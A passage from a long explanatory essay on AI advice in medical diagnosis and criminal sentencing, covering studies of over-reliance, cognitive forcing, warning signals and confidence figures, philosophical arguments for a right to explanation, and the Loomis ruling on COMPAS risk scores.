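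Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is a key part of how people assess AI advice, but their experiment could not show that it reduces over-reliance because there was no comparison group without access to the documents. How a system presents evidence probably matters too. Nearly all participants opened at least one document when it was a click away on the same screen, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. Documents can also mislead. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

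### What this means for diagnosis and sentencing

None of the four premises is true in general. People can judge opaque advice if they have another way to evaluate it, and those who can't judge it may ignore it instead of deferring to it. Most explanations do not let people tell good advice from bad, and people often don't use an explanation that takes effort to check. There is better support for the narrower claim that when a problem is hard to solve but an explanation makes the answer easy to check, people with a reason to check it will accept fewer mistakes.

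Some medical explanations could meet this condition. A system that suggests myasthenia gravis can point to the antibody result in the patient's file, which the doctor can check and interpret. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, although she still has to decide whether the spot is a tumour. Both explanations direct the doctor to evidence about the patient. A list of the factors that most influenced the model does this only if those factors are evidence of the disease.

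In sentencing, an explanation can let a judge check the data used to calculate a risk score against the court record, but she can't use it to check whether the prediction is right. Understanding the score may make it more convincing to her, but whether she should follow it depends on how accurate it has been for similar defendants.

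## Other ways to reduce over-reliance

Hospitals can also change when doctors see advice, how certain it looks, or whether they see it at all. Some of these measures make people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A warning signal has produced the most promising clinical result so far, but its only trial used errors that researchers had planted.

### A first judgement before the advice

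A hospital can require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the system's answer, so that they don't look only for findings that fit it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a person's quick judgement at the moment of decision so that they think the case through. Medicine and aviation already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30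 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on the meals with wrong advice than people who had no AI, and the designs did not improve accuracy over all the meals. Since the advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, the table implies that participants in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the advice was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice at once. The designs seem to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, which is an improvement only if following wrong advice does more harm than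 rejecting right advice.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making a first judgement works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can lower performance.

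Recording a first judgement had much the same effect on professionals. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's results agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised an answer when the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its results from the start did marginally better. Answering first took no additional time. However, radiologists who had done so were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, even though disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

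*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the American trial in which 70 doctors used a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%. The 75% average for conventional resources comes from the second group's answers before they saw the AI's.

Doctors who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's opinion did not score higher. The 3-point difference in overall scores could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence against using a first judgement as a safeguard, because the AI alone did about as well as the doctors it assisted and the researchers had planted no errors. In a trial with wrong advice,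 doctors who judged first might do better.

The doctors' first answers also influenced the AI. In the second group, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system was instructed to disregard those answers. All three of a doctor's initial diagnoses still appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore not show the model the doctor's diagnoses until the model has given its own.

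Even if a first judgement does not improve decisions, it gives the hospital the record it needs to calculate the two reliance ratios for its own doctors.

### A trial of a warning signal

A hospital can instead mark the advice that most needs checking. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, published as a preprint in June 2026. To take part, doctors needed at least 10 hours of training in using language models. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

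The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. It was the average of confidence ratings from three language models made by different companies. In the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues set these rules for the light:

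- Red: the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange: the average is at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident. The usual warning about AI errors still appears.

If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and produce a red light, even though two of the models gave high confidence ratings. According to the registration, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so only the other two were independent of it.

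Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect is probably real but could be small. The score depends heavily on the final diagnosis. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists 18 points for the most accurate choice, 9 for a reasonable one, and no more than 1 for each of the other answers.

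The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If all of it came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain on those was about 15 points. But some of it may have come from the cases with sound advice, where an encouraging rating could persuade a doctor to accept advice she would otherwise have doubted. It is also unclear which of the two cues helped, because the same doctors saw both.

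If this trial is comparable with the earlier Pakistani one, the warning signal made up for about half of the 14 points that doctors lost there because of flawed advice. The estimate is rough because the second trial used a newer version of ChatGPT and had no group that received only sound advice.

### When the warning is wrong

The signal may work less well on a language model's own errors. A planted error can conflict with the patient's file, so another model has a fair chance of detecting it. But a model that produces a wrong answer itself may also rate that answer as plausible, for the same reasons it produced it. Models from other companies are trained on much of the same medical text and may make the same mistake. All three could then give high confidence to a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor would see a green light beside it.

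This could be worse than having no signal. A doctor who has learned to look for red lights may examine the other recommendations less carefully, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag.

False warnings cause the opposite problem, and they become more common as the advice improves. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. The table shows how this hypothetical light would perform on 1,000 recommendations when half are wrong, as in the trial, and when a tenth are wrong.

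| | Half the advice wrong | A tenth of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a red light | 400 | 80 |
| Right advice with a red light | 100 | 180 |
| Share of red lights that are correct | 80% | 31% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 100 | 20 |

In the second setting, more than two-thirds of the red lights are false alarms. Doctors who follow them will reject good advice, and others may learn to ignore them. A hospital would need to test the signal at its AI system's real error rate and report separately how doctors respond when the signal is wrong.

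### Checking the doctor's own decision

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the first judgement and AI checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement. Clinicians enter their own notes, diagnosis and treatment in the patient's record, and a program called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, looks for mistakes. A green tick means that it found none. Clinicians can open or ignore a yellow alert. Only a serious problem triggers a red alert, which they must read before they continue.

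*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the program across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The clinics did not choose at random which clinicians got the program, and the researchers worked for Penda, the county government and OpenAI, which makes the model.

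Korom and colleagues also report that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts if the threshold for triggering them is too low. Even in the final study, 45% of visits with the program initially triggered a red alert, though this share later fell to 35%. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that clinicians were learning from the program. Some of it may instead reflect more complete records, since missing vital signs, such as temperature, also triggered red alerts.

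The benefit to patients is less certain. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of a language model at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the difference favoured the model but was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of clinicians' decisions did improve. The researchers did not measure over-reliance directly, because they did not count how often a false alert made a clinician abandon a correct decision.

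### Confidence figures and withheld advice

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If a calibrated system makes 100 diagnoses with 80% confidence each, about 80 are correct. A doctor can use these figures to spend her time on the less certain diagnoses.

People do not necessarily use the confidence figure this way. In one condition tested by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, but they did no better than participants who saw the same explanation without the figure. The rating in the trial by Qazi and colleagues was also a kind of confidence figure, and the result was better, perhaps because doctors could tell from the colour how to interpret the number. Calibration also requires someone to compare the figures with patients' final diagnoses.

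A system can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. Suppose it is wrong about 30 of 200 scans and withholds its answer on the 50 with the lowest confidence, which include 20 of its errors. Its accuracy on the remaining 150 is 93%, up from 85% on all 200. The doctor sees fewer wrong answers, but she also loses 30 right ones, and the scans left to her may be hard for her too. Everett and colleagues describe a way to reduce these drawbacks. In 2020, Wilder and colleagues trained a program that detects cancer in lymph nodes to perform best where pathologists are weakest and to defer to them when appropriate.

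The screen should clearly show that the system has withheld its answer. Otherwise a radiologist might assume that an unmarked scan is normal.

*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) proposes a similar design for bail decisions, called the Handoff Tree. It attaches an error rate to each prediction and leaves the decision to the judge if that rate is too high. One aim is to make judges more critical of recommendations to detain, which are often wrong. For example, a court might allow an error rate of 20%. If 10% of low-risk defendants offend, the prediction that one of them will not offend is wrong 10% of the time, so the system would show it to the judge. But if 35% of defendants in the "high risk" group offend, the prediction that one of them will offend is wrong 65% of the time, so the system would give no advice. With realistic error rates,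 the tree might almost never recommend detention. It remains a proposal, without evidence of how judges would respond to it.

### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that systems stop recommending answers. In his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which possibilities to consider and the system gives the evidence for and against each, so there is no recommendation to accept without thinking. A doctor who suspects ALS would see which of the patient's findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then do the same for myasthenia gravis.

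The closest clinical test is the trial by Everett and colleagues. Their system listed the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses in a table, with brief evidence for and against each. But the system also ranked its own diagnoses, so the result does not show how doctors would do with the evidence alone.

Evidence can also be wrong. The system told one doctor that a patient had a fever, although the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. The doctor noticed and the system corrected itself. This error was easy to catch because the file contained the temperature. A misleading choice of evidence would be harder to spot, especially as the model in this trial tended to repeat diagnoses that doctors had given it. Weighing evidence for several diseases also takes longer than reading one answer, so a busy doctor may ask only about the disease she already has in mind.

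### Training

Training is the least intrusive measure because it leaves the system unchanged, but a 20-hour course did not prevent the errors in the earlier Pakistani trial. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which intervening when doctors made a decision worked better than teaching them about their biases beforehand. The second Pakistani trial is consistent with this, because the warning signal helped doctors who had already been trained.

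Better courses may still help. Skitka's students followed fewer false prompts after learning specifically about automation bias, but they missed just as many events. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a chatbot. Such practice could teach students what a plausible wrong answer looks like, which a lecture alone may not.

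### Which measures could work in court

A court should first find out whether its judges rely on scores too much or too little. Judges in Utah overrode most of the PSA's recommendations for release without cash bail. If those recommendations were sound, any measure that made judges follow the PSA less often, whatever it recommended, would make matters worse.

Courts could easily introduce a first judgement, in which the judge notes a provisional decision before opening the score and making a final one. The court would then learn how often scores change decisions. The note should be private. Clinicians at Penda found it uncomfortable to reverse a plan they had already explained to a patient, and a judge may find it even harder to reverse a decision announced in open court.

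Presenting evidence for and against a decision would also suit a courtroom, where lawyers on both sides can challenge it. The system would still have to give the judge useful information, which Pennsylvania's sentencing tool did not. Warnings could help catch errors in facts already on record. For example, a program could flag a file that lists four prior convictions when the court's records show three, and a clerk could resolve the discrepancy the same day.

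Warnings about the prediction itself, confidence figures and withheld advice are much harder to transfer from medicine to the courts, because they all need reliable error rates. A hospital can compare a classifier's answers with biopsy results within weeks. A court may have to wait months to see how a defendant behaves on bail, or years after sentencing, and it gets no such feedback about those it jails.

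Developers can estimate error rates from old cases, but the estimates will be least reliable for the kinds of defendants whom judges usually jail. Judges also have little chance to learn from experience which warnings to believe. Training could partly make up for this by having judges practise on old cases in which the court released the defendant and the outcome is known. They could work through a hundred in a few days and see after each one whether the score had misled them.

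## Why a person may be owed reasons for a decision

A doctor or judge needs an explanation of an AI system's advice only if it helps her decide well. The patient or defendant may also have a claim to reasons, even if giving them doesn't make decisions more accurate. The main arguments for this claim are stronger in court than in the clinic, and they mostly support a right to know the rules and evidence behind a decision rather than the inner workings of a model.

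If a court found that judges make as many mistakes with an explanation of a risk score as without one, it could reasonably stop giving the explanation to judges. It would still have to decide whether to give it to the defendant, who might notice that one of the convictions on his file is his brother's, or might simply want to know why he is going to prison.

### Correcting mistakes and planning ahead

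In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model that evaluated teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. They could not tell whether the model had used a wrong figure or what they should have done differently. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to introduce what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a person's ability to influence the rules of an institution, to follow those rules in pursuit of her own goals, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

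1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has authority over them and they cannot avoid it.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People have a right to whatever protection meets these conditions.
6. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

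A criminal court clearly has this kind of authority, since a defendant cannot decline to take part. The claim that explanations protect people better than the alternatives is more doubtful, because independent auditors might catch unfair decisions without explaining any of them to the people affected.

Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have complained. To see that they had grounds for a complaint, they would have needed to know why the employers considered the test relevant.

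The case shows that a bare score is often not enough for the person who receives it, but not that every applicant needs an explanation, because a regulator who examined the test could have protected all of them at once. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that openness about an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to let people contest decisions or plan around them.

Vredenburgh asks institutions to state the relevant rules in general terms, the main reasons for them, and what people can usually do to get a better result, but not to disclose the inner workings. Because many people could not use this information unaided, she would also give them free expert help, such as a caseworker or a legal aid lawyer. She would forbid any high-stakes procedure that imposes harm and is so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. She acknowledges that people cannot use an explanation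 to overturn a decision unless there is somewhere to appeal.

*No right to an explanation* argues against a right to explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Vredenburgh's argument for such a right is most vulnerable where the decision is minor, or where an independent check would catch mistakes just as well. But a prison sentence is not minor, and nobody is better placed than the defendant to notice that a conviction on his record belongs to someone else.

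### Answering for the use of power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. For example, the head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of places, without any legislature's approval, by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Even if the change were an improvement, Lazar would still ask whether the company had followed proper procedures and who had given it the authority to make the change.

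His argument has three premises:

1. People may govern others only if they follow proper procedures and have authority from the political community.
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of that community can find out whether they do.
3. Members of the community can find this out only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.
4. Therefore, people who use a system to govern others must be able to explain how they make decisions with it.

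The second premise is the most surprising, because it makes the right to govern depend on what other people can know. Lazar defends it with an imaginary town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up litter but cannot prove that he has authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority. Even if one replies that the constable has authority and merely lacks proof, people would still have good reason to demand the proof, so the practical conclusion is much the same.

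The explanation Lazar wants would cover the rules, the evidence, the people responsible, and whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the result. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how useful such an explanation can be. The government used a program to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had earned nothing. Lazar cites it as a system that applied a rule it should not have applied. Vredenburgh adds that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning how the program had handled their own files.

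Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. A public account of how a system works in general may therefore be enough to meet that duty. A legislature could use such an account to supervise a risk score, but a defendant could not learn from it why his own score is high. On Vredenburgh's argument, the defendant has a stronger claim to an explanation, because he has to contest the decision.

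### Reasons as commitments

Another argument comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose books include *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009). It concerns what a judge does when she states a reason:

1. A reason is more general than the decision it supports.
2. A judge who gives a reason commits herself to giving it weight in other cases it covers.
3. Other people can compare her later decisions with the reason and object if she ignores it.
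4. Therefore, giving reasons makes it harder to treat like cases differently.

If a judge shortens a burglar's sentence because he is 19, she implies that being 19 is a reason for leniency in other cases too. The lawyer for the next 19-year-old can quote her. She may still impose a longer sentence if the second crime was worse, but she has to point to the difference. The drawback is that a broad reason may commit her to a bad result in a later case she had not foreseen.

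Katz and Zamir (2025) write in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that giving reasons should make judges think more carefully and follow the law more strictly, but that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any reasons at all.

A points-based score can be consistent without reasons, because two defendants with the same entries always get the same result. But if the form records only the number of convictions, a defendant who stole food can get the same score as one who robbed a neighbour at knifepoint, and somebody has to decide whether the two cases are actually alike.

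An explanation of a complex model's output does not create the kind of commitment Schauer describes. It may show that youth raised one defendant's estimated risk, but youth can still affect the estimate differently in the next case. Only a person or an institution can adopt the reason and answer for applying it consistently.

### Whether judges' reasons are any better

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people expect more transparency from algorithms than humans can provide. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. She may list the factors she considered without knowing how she came to weigh them as she did. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn her view of whether a witness was honest, because they did not see the witness themselves.

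Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to an explanation. They think it should require the kind of reasons that people ordinarily give each other, such as which factors mattered and what would have changed the result. They object to demands to inspect a system's internal processes, especially if these demands lead governments to choose a less accurate system. The Psychologist, reporting a similar argument by another team, adds that this argument's strength depends on clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

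Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, it is not a mistake to demand more transparency from them. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar across people, so we know roughly what can go wrong. AI systems vary much more, and they may discriminate in ways that nobody thinks to look for. For example, the network that learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays made a harmless-looking error that no radiologist would make. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

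Lazar replies that the explanations he wants do not require anyone to have insight into their own mind. A court can show which rules it applied, what evidence it used and who made the decision, even if the judge is mistaken about her motives.

Schauer's argument suggests that a judge's stated reason can constrain her even if it wasn't her real reason. Suppose she says she shortened a sentence because of the defendant's age, when in fact she liked his manner. The next young defendant can still hold her to the stated reason, and a higher court can still reject it if it is a bad reason in law.

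The double-standard objection is strong against a demand to trace every calculation in a network, since judges are not asked to trace the activity in their brains. It is weaker against a demand to know which rules and evidence led to a decision and who is responsible for it, because courts can already provide that information. Requiring better reasons from judges could also remove the double standard.

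### Whether disclosure invites gaming

People who know the rules may satisfy them without achieving what the rules are for. Vredenburgh gives the example of a university ranking that uses recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. A university could build a gym to rise in the ranking without making its students better off. She suggests telling people what causes the desired outcome, so they have a reason to pursue that instead.

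Lazar would allow officials to keep some details from the people affected and explain them confidentially to elected representatives. This is sensible for military systems, and perhaps for programs that detect tax fraud, but it is a poor solution for sentencing, because a defendant cannot respond to evidence that only a legislative committee has seen.

Gaming the score is also a smaller danger in court than in many other settings. A defendant cannot change his age or erase a conviction. If he finds and keeps a job to lower his score, the court should welcome the result. Prosecutors may have more opportunity, since they could add a charge to raise a score that counts pending charges. But they handle so many cases that they might work this out even if the formula were secret.

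### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Lazar responds to the philosopher Alex John London, who argues from such cases that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain.

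Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. A hospital that prefers a system because its reasoning sounds right could make a similar mistake.

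Lazar mostly accepts this argument for medicine but denies that it extends to government. Researchers can test a medical system in trials, patients generally have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. These conditions are often missing when officials use a system to control people. He adds that an argument from good results alone would also justify rule by a wise dictator.

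### A cancer detector and a sentencing tool

Two imaginary systems can test this reply. One detects breast cancer in mammograms and is right about 98% of women who have cancer and 98% of those who do not. The other predicts for a judge whether an offender will commit another crime within five years, and it is right about 98% of offenders. Nobody can explain how either system reaches its answers. Many people would accept the cancer detector but object if a judge lengthened a man's sentence because of the sentencing tool.

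Neither the likelihood nor the severity of a mistake can account for this difference, because the two systems are equally accurate and a missed cancer can be worse than an unnecessary year in prison. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' research for the British government, did find that people's trust in an algorithm depended partly on how likely a bad outcome seemed and how severe it would be.

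People may object because they doubt that the sentencing tool could be as accurate as the thought experiment assumes. That doubt is reasonable for real tools, given the selective labels problem. But anyone who still objects after accepting the assumption must have some other reason.

A defendant has more reason than a patient to ask for a justification, because he is sentenced without his consent, while a patient can refuse a biopsy. A patient and her doctor also both want to know whether she has cancer, but a defendant's interests conflict with the court's when it adds a year to his sentence to protect other people from the risk he poses.

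The two systems also differ in how much of the decision they settle. The detector's result answers the doctor's main question, while the sentencing tool's result answers only one of the judge's, since she must also consider how serious the crime was and how far the man is to blame. If he asks what he did to deserve the extra year, the reason the tool provides is a predicted crime that he has not committed. Vredenburgh writes that punishment is legitimate only if people had the opportunity to avoid it by following the rules. A man who does not know what raised his predicted risk could have avoided the extra year only by not committing the original crime at all.

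These reactions can reverse if the two systems are used differently. Suppose a public hospital has ten places for a new treatment and uses an opaque score to choose among 50 women. A woman who gets no place has a good claim to know the rule, because she has not consented to its use and her interests conflict with those of the other patients. Now suppose a prison uses the sentencing tool only to decide whom to offer an extra training course, which has places for everyone and is optional. An inmate has much less to complain about. This suggests that the claim to reasons depends more on what an institution does with a result than on whether the institution is a hospital or a court.

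If the sentencing tool really were 98% accurate, rejecting it would also harm people, because judges would sometimes release defendants they could have known would hurt somebody. Someone who thinks punishment exists only to prevent crime may therefore accept the tool, provided the public controls how courts use it, but someone who thinks punishment must also be deserved will reject it however accurate it becomes.

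### Explanation and justification

An explanation shows a defendant how a result came about, while a justification shows that it was right. The invented points score described earlier gave a 22-year-old ten points more than the average defendant, six of them because of his age. The full breakdown of his points is a complete and faithful explanation of the score, but it gives no reason why he should spend longer in prison.

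Age is a difficult case because a defendant's youth can support either a longer or a shorter sentence. A young defendant's higher risk supports a longer one if the aim is to protect the public. But many people also consider young defendants less to blame, which may be why judges in Virginia were lenient with them.

One compromise is for the court to set a range based on blame and use risk only to choose a sentence within it. Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and the court considers two to four years fair for a 40-year-old and one to three years fair for a 20-year-old. If the older man is low risk and the younger man is high risk, the older man gets two years and the younger man gets three. The younger man serves longer although he is less blameworthy, even though the court stayed within both ranges. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much safety should count relative to blame,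 and more detail about the risk score could not settle that.

A factor can also predict crime without being the defendant's fault. People from one neighbourhood may be more likely to be arrested again because the police patrol it more heavily. Lazar argues that an explanation can help by showing that a system relied on a mere correlation where the decision required a judgement about cause or fault. The explanation lets people see that the decision still lacks a justification.

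A decision can also have a justification that does not explain it. A judge might choose a sentence that the law supports, but only because she dislikes the defendant's accent. Showing that the law permits the sentence would not reveal her reason. Lazar therefore thinks that people need to know how officials reached a decision as well as whether it was a good one. The same problem arises if a court copies a rationale from a language model, since such rationales often leave out what influenced the model's answer.

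A useful statement to the defendant would separate the factors behind his risk score from the court's reasons for the sentence. It might tell him that the score counted four earlier convictions, that the judge imposed two years for the burglary and one more because of his risk of reoffending, and why the court believes that risk justifies the extra year. He could then argue that he has only three earlier convictions, or that the court should not punish him for a prediction. If he received only the list of factors, he could correct errors in it but would not have the court's reasons to challenge.

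### What a patient still needs to know

Before a patient consents to a procedure, she needs to know what the doctor proposes to do, what it is likely to achieve, its risks and the alternatives. A doctor can explain all of this without knowing how an AI cancer detector works.

Telling a woman that the cancer detector is 98% accurate would mislead her, because many positive results are false when a condition is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a woman with a positive result has only about a one in three chance of having the disease. She needs this figure, along with the risks of the procedure and of waiting, to decide about a biopsy.

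When an AI system recommends a treatment, the patient needs to know what the system was designed to achieve. It may rank treatments by how long patients survive, while she may prefer a slightly shorter life with fewer side effects. Unless someone tells her how it ranks them, she may mistake the designers' priorities for a medical fact.

She may also want to contest a diagnosis. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that this requires four kinds of information:

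- **Data:** what information about her the system used. She may notice that her record omits an earlier operation.
- **Bias:** whether the system works less well for some patients. It may miss more cancers in women with dense breast tissue, for example.
- **Performance:** how often it is wrong, and in which direction.
- **Division of labour:** what the system did and what the doctors did. A radiologist who judged the image before seeing the system's answer provides a more independent opinion than one who only approved it.

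Ploug and Holm consider this demand weaker than those in many proposals for explainable AI, and no stricter than the standard for doctors. A patient who has this information can ask for a correction to her record or for another radiologist to read the scan, without needing to understand the network.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that a post hoc explanation can help clinicians justify their decisions even if it only approximates the system's reasoning. If a heat map highlights a spot that the radiologist also finds suspicious, she can show it to the patient and describe what she sees. But she should present the finding as her own medical reason for a biopsy, not as proof of how the system reached its answer.

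Few patients will want all of this information. The participants in the BritainThinks research had little personal interest in the details of algorithms, but they thought that the public and experts should be able to see them. A doctor could therefore begin with what the patient needs to decide, and the hospital could make the rest available to her or to an expert acting for her.

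## What the law requires courts and hospitals to explain

Defendants can usually check the facts that went into a risk score, but the main American rulings have not made vendors reveal how they calculate it. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions, but the regulation granting it does not cover criminal courts. Patients can generally get their records, but neither the EU nor the United States clearly entitles them to an explanation of a diagnostic system's output. In several of these areas, a person's rights depend on how heavily the decision-maker relied on the system.

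### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American judgment on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the other three charges when sentencing him.

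The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales, which covered pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It also warned that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

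Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that judges did not know whether it compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

On appeal, Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees. He made three claims:

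- **Accuracy:** he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not test the score because Northpointe kept its method secret.
- **Individual treatment:** COMPAS predicts how groups behave, while a sentence should fit the individual.
- **Sex:** COMPAS took into account that he was a man.

The court rejected all three, and no justice dissented. For his argument about accuracy, Loomis relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis and his judge had the same COMPAS report. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, so he could correct any mistakes. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

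This is a fair answer to a complaint about hidden facts, but it works less well for a complaint about a hidden method. Loomis could correct an error in the number of arrests, but he could not show how much the error had raised his score or argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The judge knew as little as Loomis did, which made the hearing more equal but did not make the score easier to dispute.

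On individual treatment, the court accepted that COMPAS cannot identify a particular high-risk person. It noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. But it found the score acceptable as one piece of information among several.

The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because Northpointe had not disclosed this. Loomis thought that being a man raised his score, while the state's lawyers believed that the program only compared him with other men. The court held that considering sex makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. It therefore approved the use of sex without knowing how the program used it. Loomis had not claimed that this violated equal protection, which might have been a better basis for his objection.

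### The limits and the warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges also may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to reconcile with what the court permits. A judge may use a low score to divert an offender from prison. If she does this regularly, a high score becomes a reason for prison, because offenders with high scores are not diverted. Judges in Virginia drew a similar inference from an empty box on their worksheets.

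Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now include a written notice of the limits. The notice should also give five cautions:

- Northpointe has treated COMPAS as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weights the factors or determines the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
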